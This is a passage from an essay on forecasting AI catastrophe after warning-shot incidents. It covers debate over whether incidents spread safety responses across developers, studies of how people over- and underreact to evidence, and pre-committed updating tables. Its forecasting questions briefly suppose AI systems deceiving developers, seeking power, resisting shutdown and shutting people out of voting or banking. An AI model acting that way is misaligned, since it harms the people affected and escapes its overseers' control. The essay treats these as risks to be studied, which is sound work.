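Many replies accept that governments did badly on COVID-19 but dispute how much follows from it. Kokotajlo answered that governments can be bad at one thing and good at something harder, so a single failure is weak evidence. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the post offered counterexamples, including the Y2K bug fixes, the American programme that helped secure Soviet weapons after the Cold War, and asteroid tracking. A defender of Soares replied that AI is harder than any of these. Another commenter pointed out that campaigners in other fields expect a significant reform to take six to ten years to pass, which would make 2022 far too early to call the effort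 a failure.

A different reply was that COVID-19 may not have been a warning shot about laboratories, since many officials believed the virus had come from animals. Oliver Habryka expected the same problem with AI. He guessed that after an incident people would say the company's chief executive was evil and the event showed nothing about AI systems in general. People explained the Uber and Cruise accidents in a similar way, with some truth, but blaming one company gives the others an excuse to carry on as before.

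The most important reply for forecasting spread between developers came from AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah. They said they had mainly hoped a warning shot would make AI companies do more safety work, rather than lead to government action, and the failure to ban gain-of-function research is weak evidence about that. The objection is fair, although company action and government action can't be separated completely. After Three Mile Island, companies and the regulator acted at the same time, and the companies had good reason to fear what the regulator would do if they did nothing.

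Several people also put numbers on their views:

| Source | What the number refers to | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Governments can be brought to act sensibly on AI risk, especially after warning shots | 10%, with a question mark |
| NickGabs, a commenter | Governments take some action aimed at existential risk from AI | 20% |
| NickGabs | That action is good enough to reduce the risk meaningfully | 5–10% |
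| Thomas Larsen | After a warning shot, people put more into safety and become more careful about capabilities | About 80% |
| Eli Lifland | After a warning shot, the AI safety community has enough influence to get a good plan carried out | 35% |
| Lifland | Warning shots make the difference between doom and a good future | 0.66% |
| A prediction market | By 2028 a prominent event makes mainstream AI researchers take the risk more seriously | 7% |

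The chances range from 0.66% to 80%, but much of that spread comes from differences between the questions. Lifland reached 0.66% by multiplying four numbers: a 75% chance of a warning shot, a 50% chance that the safety community has a good plan ready, the 35% in the table, and a 5% chance that the plan then makes the difference. Larsen put the chance of a warning shot below 10% and the chance that the extra effort afterwards would be enough at 70%. Multiplying these by his 80% gives less than 5.6%.

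Larsen's 80% is the closest to what the forecaster needs. It also met the most resistance, because he expected OpenAI to shift most of its resources to safety, and Habryka offered to bet against it. All of these people said or implied that they were guessing, and they wrote before any incident on the scale of the Hugging Face breach. Their numbers are useful mainly for showing that well-informed people disagreed widely about the same step in the argument.

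### A range for the chance of spread

The industry as a whole changed after one of the three main cases. A forecaster could turn that into a probability with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one to the number of successes and two to the number of cases, giving 2/5, or 40%. This happens to match the figure assumed earlier, but the match is no reason for extra confidence in it. Someone who started with no idea of the true rate and then saw one success in three cases should be 90% confident that the rate is between about 10% and 75%.

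Even that range overstates the strength of the evidence, because it treats the cases as random draws. People remember Three Mile Island partly because it changed an industry, and they discuss Cruise partly because Waymo went on to flourish without it. An accident that changed nothing outside one company usually leaves little record outside an archive.

Studying only famous accidents can make responses seem to spread more often than they do. In a hypothetical set of 100 serious accidents, the response spreads after 20. If an accident has a 50% chance of becoming famous when the response spreads and a 10% chance when it doesn't, there will be 10 famous cases with spread and 8 without. A forecaster who studies only those cases will put the rate at 56% when it is really 20%. She could correct for this by dividing the odds by five, the ratio of the two chances of becoming famous, but nobody knows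 the ratio for real accidents.

The record is also biased in the other direction, because companies that quietly fix a fault after reading about a rival's accident don't appear in any list of responses. It probably understates how often changes that take little effort spread, since those are the easiest to make quietly, while a halt that lasts for months is harder to hide.

For these reasons, it makes more sense to give separate ranges for different kinds of spread. The following are judgements based on the cases and on how little AI has in common with nuclear power in 1979:

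| What happens after an incident at one AI developer | Defensible range |
|---|---|
| At least one rival makes a cheap or temporary change within three months | 50–85% |
| At least one rival makes a costly and lasting change within a year | 15–45% |
| Nearly all rivals do so within a year | 5–20% |

The first range is high because Toyota and Nvidia stopped testing within days of the Tempe crash, and five carmakers gave NTSB the kind of answer it wanted. The second is much lower because no other company in the table of responses to Tempe came close to Uber's nine-month pause. Waymo's growth after Cruise's accident also shows that a rival can do well by carrying on. The third would be close to zero without Three Mile Island.

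A forecaster should move towards the top of a range if rivals' models turn out to have the same fault, if the fix costs little, or if a regulator or insurer asks each developer by name to adopt it. She should move towards the bottom if the response is a long halt in training, or if most people blame the incident on one company's management. If a new law bound every developer, these ranges would no longer apply, because the change would not depend on rivals choosing to follow.

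In the five-developer example, the forecast was 12.02% with one developer's response and no followers. It was 10.76% if one more developer halved its risk, and 6.86% if all five did so and the four rivals were only copying. Take the second and third rows of the table, and suppose for simplicity that either one rival follows or all of them do:

| | No rival follows | One follows | All follow | Forecast |
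|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low end of the ranges | 85% | 10% | 5% | 11.64% |
| Middle | 70% | 20% | 10% | 11.25% |
| High end | 55% | 25% | 20% | 10.67% |

This disagreement about spread changes the forecast by only about one percentage point. Most of that difference comes from the small chance that every rival follows, so a forecaster with limited time should refine that estimate first. Even with the highest estimate of spread, the forecast stays well above the 9.42% from before the incident. Returning to that level would require a chance close to 50% that all the rivals follow.

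## How people overreact and underreact to single events

A forecaster *overreacts* if she changes her forecast more than Bayes' rule requires, given her prior beliefs and how strongly the evidence favours one hypothesis over another. She *underreacts* if she changes it too little. By this definition, a large change can be correct.

Suppose a forecaster raises the five-developer forecast from 9.42% to 14% after learning only that an incident has happened, before anyone has responded. This is an overreaction, because the correct figure is 11.68%. If investigators have already traced the incident to the shared weakness, the correct figure is 18.46%, and the same move to 14% is an underreaction.

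Researchers often measure the error as a weight, *w*, on the evidence:

posterior odds = prior odds × (likelihood ratio)^*w*

A weight of 1 gives Bayes' rule, a higher weight is an overreaction and a lower weight is an underreaction. The forecaster who moves her forecast to 14% after hearing only that the incident happened has a weight of about 2, as if she had heard of two independent incidents instead of one.

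Outside a laboratory, overreaction and underreaction are hard to prove because nobody knows the true likelihood ratio. Someone who raises their forecast to 14% may simply think that incidents are four times as likely with the weakness as without it. Most of the evidence therefore comes from experiments with cards, coins and coloured balls, where the researchers set the probabilities and so know the right answer.

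### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, told 500 people online that a computer had picked one of two decks of cards, green or purple, with equal probability. One deck had more diamonds, and the other had more spades in the same proportion. Participants saw one card from the chosen deck and estimated the chance that it came from each. In the hardest version, diamonds made up 50.5% of one deck and 49.5% of the other, so seeing a diamond should have moved people only from 50% to 50.5%. In the easiest version, one card should have moved them to about 95%.

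People inferred too much from weak cards and too little from strong ones. They treated the weakest cards as about twice as informative as they were. Overreaction turned to underreaction at a card that should have moved their estimate to 64%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

This experiment suggests that earlier researchers mostly found underreaction because they hadn't tested weak evidence. A survey of the field lists more than 500 experimental treatments of this type in 21 papers, and in all of them each card or ball justified a probability of at least 60%.

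The researchers fitted a curve to the answers. If *S* is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, people on average behaved as if it were 0.88 × *S*^0.76. The next table applies that curve to the running example:

| True likelihood ratio | Ratio people act on | Correct forecast | Forecast with the typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.16 | 9.71% | 9.88% |
| 2 | 1.95 | 11.68% | 11.60% |
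| 5 | 3.55 | 14.59% | 13.57% |
| 20 | 7.62 | 17.23% | 15.64% |

The bare news of an incident has a ratio of 2, which is close to the crossover between overreaction and underreaction, so people will probably update on it by nearly the right amount. They will probably do much worse with the weeks of interviews, leaks and commentary that follow a famous incident, most of which are barely informative. Ten independent stories with a ratio of 1.1 each should raise the forecast from 9.42% to 12.56%, but a reader who makes the typical error on each story will raise it to 14.21%. The same reader will update too little when investigators publish decisive evidence.

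That calculation assumes people take in the stories one at a time. When Augenblick and colleagues showed participants three cards at once, they inferred less from them than from a single card as strong as all three combined. Someone who reads all ten stories in one sitting may not overreact at all.

Most participants also bought at least one card when the cards were too weak to be worth the price, and 81% bought too few when the cards were strong. A forecaster who followed an incident hour by hour and then skipped the technical report would be making the same mistake.

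Because the stakes in the experiment were small, Augenblick and colleagues also looked at prices from more than 20,000 sporting events and from options on the S&P 500 share index. They could not observe how informative each piece of news was, so they used the time left before the outcome as a stand-in. News about where the index will be in three months is usually weak, while news the day before is strong. Option prices moved too much when the outcome was months away and, in the last two weeks, about the right amount or too little. A forecast of AI catastrophe is usually a long way from its deadline, which suggests that the daily news will move it too much. (Prices also reflect traders' attitudes to risk, so they are an imperfect record of what anyone believed.)

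### Strength and weight

The psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky proposed that people misjudge evidence because they attend to how extreme it looks, which they called its *strength*, and neglect how reliable it is, its *weight*. "The Weighing of Evidence and the Determinants of Confidence" (Griffin and Tversky, 1992) gives the example of a letter of recommendation. The letter's warmth is its strength and the writer's credibility is its weight.

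Suppose a coin lands on one side 70% of the time, and you don't know which side. Getting 32 heads in 60 flips is stronger evidence that it favours heads than getting four heads in five, although the shorter series looks more convincing. The strength of the evidence depends only on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails. That difference is four in the long series and three in the short one, so the likelihood ratios are about 30 and 13.

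Griffin and Tversky predicted that people would be overconfident when the strength of evidence is high and its weight is low, and underconfident in the reverse case. In one of their studies, students interviewed each other for five minutes, then predicted their own and each other's choices in a game where players could cooperate or betray. The interview gave them a vivid impression of the other student but little information. They were 84% confident in their predictions about themselves and 83% confident in those about the other student, but they were right 81% and 68% of the time, respectively.

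A single dramatic AI incident is like the four heads in five flips. It has great strength but little weight, because it is only one event. A database of several hundred minor test failures, slightly more common at developers that use a certain training method, is closer to the 32 heads in 60 flips. People will probably update less on the database than on the incident, even though the database may deserve the larger update.

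Tversky also describes an experiment in which people underreacted because they didn't consider the alternative. Participants had to guess which of two cities a bomb had been aimed at. When it fell far from one city and even farther from the other, they were dramatically underconfident that the nearer one was the target. Such a large miss was unlikely for either target, but far less likely for the more distant one. Similarly, an incident that would be unlikely given a shared weakness can still be good evidence for one, if it would be much less likely under the alternative.

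### When the world itself may have changed

After an incident, a forecaster may also ask whether something has changed, such as whether the latest models have a danger that last year's lacked. Massey and Wu (2005) ran three experiments on this question in *Detecting Regime Shifts*. Balls were drawn from an urn of mostly red balls, but before any draw the source could switch permanently to an urn of mostly blue ones. Participants knew how different the urns were and how likely a switch was.

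Massey and Wu hypothesised that people respond to the balls and pay too little attention to the system producing them, a tendency they call *system neglect*. It implies that people overreact relatively more when the system is stable and the balls are uninformative, and underreact relatively more when switches are common and the balls are informative.

The relative wording matters because people underreacted in 11 of the 12 conditions in the first experiment, in which 40 participants gave probabilities. In the most changeable and precise condition, a blue ball should typically have raised the estimate by 23 percentage points but raised it by 12. In the most stable and noisy condition, it should have raised the estimate by 5.6 points but raised it by 2.2. The shortfall in points was larger in the changeable condition, as predicted, but it was smaller as a share of the correct move. The paper's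 fitted model, which uses the whole sequence of answers, supports system neglect more clearly.

Their second experiment does too. They chose sequences of balls for which the correct final answers were nearly the same across conditions. The 32 participants tended to answer too high when the system was stable and noisy, and too low when it was changeable and precise.

In the third experiment, 50 participants only predicted the colour of the next ball. In the most stable and noisy condition, they first predicted blue when the chance that the urn had switched was, on average, 11%. In the most changeable and precise condition, they waited until it was 90%. Participants also changed their predictions 42% more often than they should have. The same kind of evidence produced mostly underreaction when people had to state a probability and mostly overreaction when they had to choose. Massey and Wu suggest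 that people stating a probability can adjust timidly from their last answer, whereas people making a choice can only change it completely. If this also applies to AI incidents, a regulator deciding whether to halt a developer may overreact to an incident that barely changes his stated forecast.

System neglect's prediction for AI is less clear. An incident with an unknown cause is a noisy signal, which favours overreaction. But AI is changing quickly, which favours underreaction, and the two influences may roughly cancel. The prediction is clearer once outsiders have reproduced the behaviour in several rivals' models. Then the evidence is precise and the field is still changing, so people will probably change their forecasts too little, as the card experiment also suggests.

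### From cards to catastrophes

That conclusion calls for caution because participants in these studies usually knew the probabilities. Reviewers of *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change*, a brain-imaging study of the same kind of task, point out that the experimenters displayed them on the screen, so participants didn't have to learn them by observation. After an AI incident, people have to guess the likelihood ratio, and a bad guess could easily cause a larger error than combining it incorrectly with the prior.

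In Augenblick and colleagues' experiment, overreaction and underreaction both shrank with practice over a dozen rounds, and people who did better on a short reasoning test made smaller errors. AI forecasters may be better reasoners than the average participant, but they get much less practice with serious incidents than participants got with the experiment's task.

The largest gap in these experiments is that they varied how informative the evidence was but not how horrifying it was. Horror probably increases the weight people give to an incident, but card experiments can't show by how much. They do show that people both overreact and underreact even when the evidence isn't horrifying.

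### Neglecting what one believed before

A forecaster can weigh the incident correctly and still overreact by giving too little weight to her prior, which is called *base-rate neglect*. In a well-known problem, 85% of a city's cabs are blue and 15% are green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the cab in an accident was green. The probability that the cab was green is only about 41%, because blue cabs are much more common. In one study the most common answer, given by 36% of participants, was 80%, which is the witness's accuracy with no adjustment for the share of cabs that are green.

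Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin (2019), in *Base-Rate Neglect*, model the error by raising the prior to a power α between 0 and 1. With two hypotheses, this gives:

posterior odds = (prior odds)^α × likelihood ratio

If α is 1, this is Bayes' rule, and if α is 0, the person ignores the prior. Any value in between moves the prior towards even odds before the person updates on the evidence.

Because of that pull, someone who strongly believes a hypothesis can become less confident after seeing weak evidence for it. This happens whenever the likelihood ratio is below (prior odds)^(1−α). For a belief held with 90% confidence and an α of 0.61, that threshold is about 2.4.

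Some people really do this. Griffin and Tversky told participants that a coin was biased either 60% towards heads or 60% towards tails, gave them the prior probability of each, and showed them the result of ten spins. Benjamin and colleagues compare the median answers with the correct ones. With a prior of 90% for the heads bias, they were:

| Heads in ten spins | Correct probability | Median answer |
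|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 60% |
| 6 | 95% | 70% |
| 7 | 98% | 85% |
| 8 | 99% | 93% |
| 9 | 99.6% | 99% |

Five heads in ten flips are no evidence either way, yet the median estimate fell from 90% to 60%. Six or seven heads are evidence that the coin is biased towards heads, but the median still ended below 90%.

Under the model, suppose an AI incident has a likelihood ratio of 2 and α is 0.61, an average across 14 papers. A sceptic who thinks a shared weakness is 10% likely should go to 18% but instead goes to 34%. A worried colleague who thinks it is 90% likely should go to 95% but instead drops to 88%. Both have made the same mistake, though the narrower gap between their estimates may look like healthy open-mindedness.

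Neglecting a prior may also explain why the concerned group in Rosenberg and colleagues' exercise gave a lower median forecast of catastrophe if AI caused two disasters. The neglected prior would have to be a strong belief that AI is dangerous, rather than the group's forecasts of catastrophe, because those were below 50% and neglecting a prior below 50% raises the forecast. We can't tell from the published medians whether this happened.

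People often give too little weight to the evidence as well as to the base rate, so base-rate neglect does not by itself show that they generally overreact to incidents. In experiments where people update repeatedly, Benjamin and colleagues report average powers of 0.88 on the prior and 0.53 on the evidence. With those powers, the forecaster in the running example would underreact, moving to 10.86%. With an α of 0.61 and full weight on the evidence, she would overreact, moving to 12.59%.

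The model also implies that the forecast depends on how she lists the possibilities. Suppose she splits the shared weakness into two equally likely versions, a flaw in a common training method and a flaw in common software, and the incident is equally good evidence for both. The split adds no information about the world, but with an α of 0.61 it raises her estimate of the chance of some shared weakness from 57% to 63%, because each small prior gets its own boost. A longer list of ways AI might go wrong can therefore raise a forecast by itself.

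Base-rate neglect compounds over a series of updates, because each posterior becomes the next prior and is underweighted in turn. With a power of 0.88, a piece of evidence keeps only 28% of its original weight after ten further updates, even if those updates were uninformative. Someone with this habit will always give the most weight to the latest incident and will never settle on a view, however much evidence accumulates.

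### When an incident ends well

Some incidents make people less careful. *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) studies this effect, with participants who included NASA staff. In one experiment, people judged the manager of a space mission, who made the same decisions in every version of the story. They judged the manager about as favourably when only luck had saved the mission as when it had simply succeeded, and less favourably when it had failed.

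In another study, participants steered a simulated Mars rover and decided whether to drive on when a dust storm threatened. Those who learned that rovers had come through similar storms unharmed took more risk, although everyone had the same figures for the danger. The danger apparently felt smaller to them, even if they accepted the figures.

Near misses can be partly reassuring, as in Grilo's model, so taking more risk after one isn't always a mistake. But participants in the rover task already knew the probability of damage, so they learned nothing new from earlier near misses. Nobody knows the equivalent probability for AI, so an AI near miss is informative, but treating it as a success counts only the reassuring part of the evidence.

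People can draw different lessons from the same incident depending on how it is described. In later experiments, Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin found that people became more complacent when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not happen, and more willing to protect themselves when they saw it as a disaster that almost happened. After the same incident, a developer could announce that "our safeguards contained the agent" while a journalist writes that the agent came within minutes of shutting down a hospital. A forecaster should read both accounts before judging how close the incident came to disaster.

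### Small steps and the occasional leap

Atanasov and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, analysed more than 400,000 forecasts on almost 500 geopolitical questions from a four-year tournament. The most accurate forecasters updated often and by small amounts. Less skilled forecasters tended either to keep confirming their first answer or to change it rarely but by large amounts.

The forecasters who made small updates got their advantage from their initial forecasts, so their success may not be a reason to update only slightly after an AI incident. Someone who starts close to the right answer has less to correct, and small updates may partly reflect a good initial forecast. The best evidence against this reading is that training in probabilistic reasoning improved accuracy partly by making people's updates smaller.

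Small steps also suit geopolitical questions, because most days bring weak evidence or none, and the card experiment suggests that people overreact to weak evidence. Small steps correct for this, but they are a mistake when the evidence is strong. If investigators trace an incident to the shared weakness, the forecast should go from 11.68% to 18.46% that day. A forecaster who moves at most one point a week would take seven weeks to get there. During those weeks she would know the direction of her next update, which violates conservation of expected evidence.

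The tournament's averages mostly reflect ordinary days, so they can't show how its best forecasters handled rare, decisive news. They are good evidence for updating often and for distrusting a large update that no particular fact can justify, but not for limiting the size of an update. A forecaster who worries about choosing the size while the news is fresh can choose it beforehand, when she writes down her rule for updating.

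### A test of one's own record

Forecasters can check their own records for these errors without knowing the true likelihood ratios, using a test from *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2021). On average, a person who changes her mind a lot should be learning a lot, and so should end up more certain. Someone whose forecast swings between 30% and 60% for a year without becoming more certain is probably reacting to noise.

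The test compares a forecast's movement with its uncertainty reduction. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. *Uncertainty* is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the forecast, so it is highest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%. *Uncertainty reduction* is the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end. For a Bayesian with a correct prior, movement and uncertainty reduction are equal on average. If someone says 40% and doesn't change until the answer arrives, her movement is 0.6² = 0.36 if the event happens and 0.4² = 0.16 if it doesn't. Weighted by the 40% and 60% chances of those outcomes, her average movement is 0.24. Her uncertainty also falls by 0.24, from 0.4 × 0.6 to zero.

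Suppose a forecaster estimates every month the chance that a second developer will adopt a safeguard by a deadline. It does not:

| Forecast | Change | Change squared |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | | |
| 65% | +0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 35% | −0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 60% | +0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 30% | −0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 50% | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 20% | −0.30 | 0.0900 |
| 0% (deadline passes) | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| **Total movement** | | **0.4750** |

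Uncertainty fell from 0.24 to 0, a reduction of 0.24. Her excess movement is 0.235, so she moved about twice as much as one would expect from a Bayesian.

One series is weak evidence, since even a perfect forecaster will sometimes get news that points one way and then the other. She should calculate the excess for each of a few dozen questions and check whether the average is more than about two standard errors from zero. A positive average suggests overreaction and a negative one suggests underreaction.

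The forecaster must choose which questions to test before she knows which ones had dramatic news. In the running example, the forecast correctly rises from 9.42% to 11.68% after an incident. This moves it closer to 50%, which increases her uncertainty, and the test shows an excess of 0.018. After a quiet year the forecast correctly falls to 7.91%, and the test shows a shortfall of 0.012. Weighted by their chances of 40% and 60%, the two cancel. If she tested only the years with incidents, she would wrongly conclude that she had overreacted.

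People often fail the test badly. *How Much Can I Make?* (Brown and Chan, 2025) applied it to a national survey of Americans' wage expectations and found that beliefs moved, on average, by 518% of the average reduction in uncertainty. Careless or rounded answers also count as movement, but simulations suggested that they were unlikely to explain the whole gap. Small random changes in an AI forecast would add up in the same way, so a forecaster should record a new number only when she has a reason for it.

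An average near zero doesn't show that a forecaster updates correctly either, because overreactions to weak news and underreactions to strong news could cancel out. Augenblick and colleagues dealt with this in the market data by comparing movement and uncertainty reduction separately at different lengths of time before the outcome. A forecaster can do the same by checking her updates in the last few weeks before each question's deadline separately from those in earlier months. She will need questions that end soon, such as whether a rival will publish an incident review by March, because a forecast of catastrophe by 2100 will not give her a final answer to check against.

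## Writing the updating rule before the incident

The days after a serious incident are a bad time to decide how far to move a forecast. The forecaster can decide earlier by writing a *pre-committed rule*, a table that gives a forecast for each *branch*, meaning each possible combination of incident and response. After an incident, she adopts the forecast for the branch that occurred.

### Terms that two people would apply in the same way

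She starts by defining the event she is forecasting. For "a catastrophe caused by any of the five developers in the coming year", she needs to name the developers, give the start and end dates, and set a threshold for a catastrophe, such as a million deaths.

The incident is harder to define, because people who agree that a "serious" one would change their minds may disagree about whether it has happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), written for the Forecasting Research Institute, addressed this problem by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters about which events would change their view of the danger from AI, and turning the answers into 75 forecasting questions. One question is about AI systems shutting people out of ordinary life. According to the institute's summary, events that would count include AI systems freezing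 the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year, or keeping at least 5% of voting-age citizens from voting in a national election. Another question is about power-seeking, and an event counts only if developers have to try to disable or destroy an AI that cost more than $5 million, after it has done something like hacking or manipulating people.

The question writers drafted several versions of each question. They looked for imaginary events that would satisfy the wording but miss the point, and for events that would fit the point but fail the wording. They also moved thresholds that made the answer too predictable. The forecaster can do the same, and can also try her definition on a dozen real incidents to see whether it sorts them as she would. Hers might look like this:

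- **Incident:** between 1 January and 31 December, an AI system built by one of the five developers kills someone, does more than $100 million of damage, or takes control of computers at a hospital, power company or other essential service. The developer or a government agency confirms it.
- **Response:** by 31 December, a developer has made a change that an outside auditor has examined and that will stay in force throughout the following year.

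An incident in December would leave almost no time for a response, so a careful rule would treat late incidents separately. A two-week pause would not qualify, which seems right because it lowers the forecast by only 0.04 points. The auditor can confirm that a change exists but not that it halves the developer's risk, so the halving is still the forecaster's own estimate.

Precise wording doesn't remove every ambiguity. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that two people can read a question such as "Will an AI resist being shut down?" and picture different things. Someone who already fears AI may imagine a system holding out against a powerful government, while a sceptic may imagine something harmless that still fits the wording. It helps to follow each definition with a description of the kind of event one expects.

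### The branches and today's forecast

The branches must cover every possibility without overlapping. The running example has four: no incident, an incident after which nobody responds, an incident after which only the developer that had it responds, and an incident after which all five respond. A real rule would also need branches for responses by two, three and four developers.

Not every possible event is worth a row. McCaslin and colleagues ranked their questions by *value of information*, which is how much the answer would change a person's forecast, allowing for how likely each answer is. An event that would transform the forecast but has a one in a million chance scores low, and so does a likely event that would barely change it.

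The chance of an incident in the model is already 40%. Suppose the forecaster thinks that, after an incident, there is a 30% chance that no developer responds, a 60% chance that one does and a 10% chance that all five do. To keep the example simple, she assumes each of these outcomes is as likely with the shared weakness as without it, so the responses are not evidence about the weakness. She then takes the forecasts from the earlier calculations, in which each developer that responds halves its risk.

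| Branch | Probability | Forecast | Probability × forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No incident | 60% | 7.91% | 4.75% |
| Incident, nobody responds | 40% × 30% = 12% | 11.68% | 1.40% |
| Incident, one developer responds | 40% × 60% = 24% | 10.59% | 2.54% |
| Incident, all five respond | 40% × 10% = 4% | 6.04% | 0.24% |
| **Forecast to hold today** | | | **8.93%** |

This 8.93% replaces her initial 9.42%, which was right only if developers would never change their behaviour, whatever happened. She now thinks they might change it, with a 24% chance of a response that lowers the forecast by 1.09 points and a 4% chance of one that lowers it by 5.64 points. Weighted by their probabilities, these reductions add up to 0.49 points, the difference between the two forecasts.

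If an incident happens and only one developer responds, her forecast should therefore rise by 1.66 points, from 8.93% to 10.59%. Measuring from 9.42% would give a rise of only 1.17 points, but that would count the benefit of the response as news when she had already expected some of it.

The rise doesn't come all at once:

| What she knows | Forecast |
|---|---|
| The year is about to begin | 8.93% |
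| An incident has happened | 10.46% |
| The developer that had it has responded, and the others still might | 9.94% |
| The deadline has passed and the others have not responded | 10.59% |

The developer's response lowers the forecast because it rules out the branch in which nobody responds. (The 9.94% figure is based on the assumption that this developer moves first.) The forecast rises again when the other four let the deadline pass, and ends slightly higher than on the day of the incident because a response from all five is no longer possible.

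The rise is also larger if she had expected more of the industry to respond. If she had put the chance that all five developers respond at 20% and the chance that only one does at 50%, today's forecast would be 8.75%, and it would rise by 1.84 points after only one responded.

Finally, she plans to review her forecast at the deadline for responses and whenever investigators publish their findings. She also needs to schedule a review in the middle of the year, even if nothing has happened. If incidents arrive at a steady rate, six months without one should bring the forecast down to about 8.4%, with further incident-free months taking it towards 7.91%. Without a scheduled review, she will probably raise her forecast after bad news but forget to lower it when nothing happens.

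### Why today's forecast has to be the average

Conservation of expected evidence takes two lines to prove. Let *C* be the catastrophe and *B*₁ to *B*ₙ the branches, exactly one of which will happen:

P(*C*) = P(*C* and *B*₁) + … + P(*C* and *B*ₙ)

= P(*B*₁) P(*C* | *B*₁) + … + P(*B*ₙ) P(*C* | *B*ₙ)

The first line holds because any catastrophe must happen in one of the branches. The second uses the definition of conditional probability. P(*C* | *B*₁) is the chance of a catastrophe given the first branch, which is the forecast she writes in the row for that branch.

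If her numbers don't satisfy this equation, at least one of them is wrong, but she can't tell which from the equation alone. McCaslin and colleagues built a simple version of this check into their survey. Suppose someone puts the overall chance of extinction at 5%, the chance of some event at 20%, and the chance of extinction if that event happens at 30%. The event alone then contributes 6%, which is more than the total. When answers clashed in this way, the researchers asked respondents to revise them.

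The principle allows a forecaster to predict which way her forecast will probably move. Carlsmith's essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. She should be 99% sure that her confidence will rise, but she can't raise it in advance, because the small chance of a large decrease balances the likely tiny increase. In the five-developer example, there is a 64% chance that the forecast will be lower at the end of the year than it is today. The forecaster should expect to become slightly less worried, but still leave her forecast at 8.93% for now.

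Carlsmith thinks people should usually expect to become more confident in what they already believe. Someone who considers an AI catastrophe unlikely should then expect to grow calmer over the years, and if they keep getting more worried instead, they are probably making a mistake. But there are exceptions, and Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with a good one. You are in a boat, and you think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. A waterfall would have a 10% chance of being big enough to kill you, so your chance of dying is 8%. If there isn't one, a sign a mile ahead will tell you so. You should be 80% sure that you will pass no sign and that your estimated chance of dying will rise to 10%, even though you will probably live. Someone who thinks that very powerful AI is likely to arrive and likely to be safe is in a similar position.

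Even then, by Carlsmith's bound, you should never think there is more than a 1 in *x* chance that your probability will later be *x* times as high. For example, you should give at most a 50% chance that it will double, and at most a 10% chance that it will be ten times as high. This follows from the averaging. If a forecast *p* has a chance *q* of rising to at least *xp*, those cases contribute at least *q* × *xp* to the average. The average is *p*, so *q* can't be more than 1/*x*.

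The five-developer forecast is well inside this limit. It would more than double only if investigators traced an incident to the shared weakness and nobody responded, and the chance of that is about 4%. The limit is much harder to meet for people with very low forecasts. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a sceptic whose forecast is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. Carlsmith imagines someone who stays below 0.1% because no leading scientific journal has published the case for AI risk. If there is a 10% chance that one will, and publication would raise his forecast above 1%, his forecast should already be above 0.1%.

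Carlsmith broke his own rule when he put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance of the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together, these forecasts implied that if such systems arrived, he would be about 92% confident of avoiding catastrophe. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than that. He had never written down a forecast for that case, and once he thought about it, he saw that his overall forecast was too low.

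### What people have said they would do

The best available evidence on how people would update after AI warning shots comes from two studies by the Forecasting Research Institute. Both are small, and they recorded only what people said they would believe.

For *Conditional Trees*, eight superforecasters gave quick answers on all 75 questions, spending about a minute on each. The researchers then chose 13 questions for a slower survey of the same superforecasters and 11 concerned experts, and later added two more for the superforecasters alone. Each expert answered only a few, so every question has between four and six expert answers. The target was human extinction caused by AI by 2100, which the experts on average gave a 16.8% chance and the superforecasters 0.25%. These were the answers on the warning-shot questions, with each change given as a multiple of the person's own starting forecast:

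| Event | Superforecasters: chance of it | Superforecasters: risk afterwards | Experts: chance of it | Experts: risk afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of voting, banking or travel, by 2030 | 16% | 13.4 times as high | 37% | 1.9 times |
| After a costly incident, developers or experts conclude that a leading AI system was deceptive, by 2030 | 32% | 3.2 times | 66% | 1.1 times |
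| Developers shut down an expensive AI system after it seeks power, by 2050 | 38% | 2.4 times | 54% | 1.4 times |
| AI kills over a million people, and experts judge that the world's response has not reduced the risk, by 2050 | 6% | 23 times | not asked | not asked |

Every average in the table goes up, but some of them mean very little. One superforecaster accounts for nearly all of the 13.4 average. That forecaster would have gone from 0.1% to 10%, while the other seven would on average have stayed where they were. Three of those seven would not have moved, and one would have moved down. After correcting for the number of comparisons, McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in how informative the questions were.

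The question about a million deaths comes closest to matching a row in the forecaster's table, because it combines an incident with a failed response. It also received the highest average score for value of information, again largely because of one person's strong opinion. Nobody asked what the superforecasters would think if the deaths happened and the world responded well, so we can't tell how much of the 23-fold rise comes from the deaths and how much from the failure to respond.

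Seven of the superforecasters also completed something very like a full branch table. The researchers took four of the most informative questions and listed all sixteen combinations of yes and no. Each person gave every combination a probability, with the sixteen adding up to 100%, and forecast the chance of extinction if that combination occurred. They then saw the overall forecast that their answers implied. The group's forecast would be 10.7 times its average if all four events happened and 0.3 times its average if none did.

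This exercise may have changed two superforecasters' minds. Between the main survey and the table, one raised their overall forecast from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%, while the remaining five didn't change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues think the reason may have been events in the intervening months or the work of thinking through the scenarios. If thinking through the scenarios caused the changes, that is a good reason to write a table even if no incident ever happens.

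Rosenberg and colleagues' exercise found the same direction on most of its warning-shot questions. These are medians for events by 2030, and the target is an existential catastrophe by 2100:

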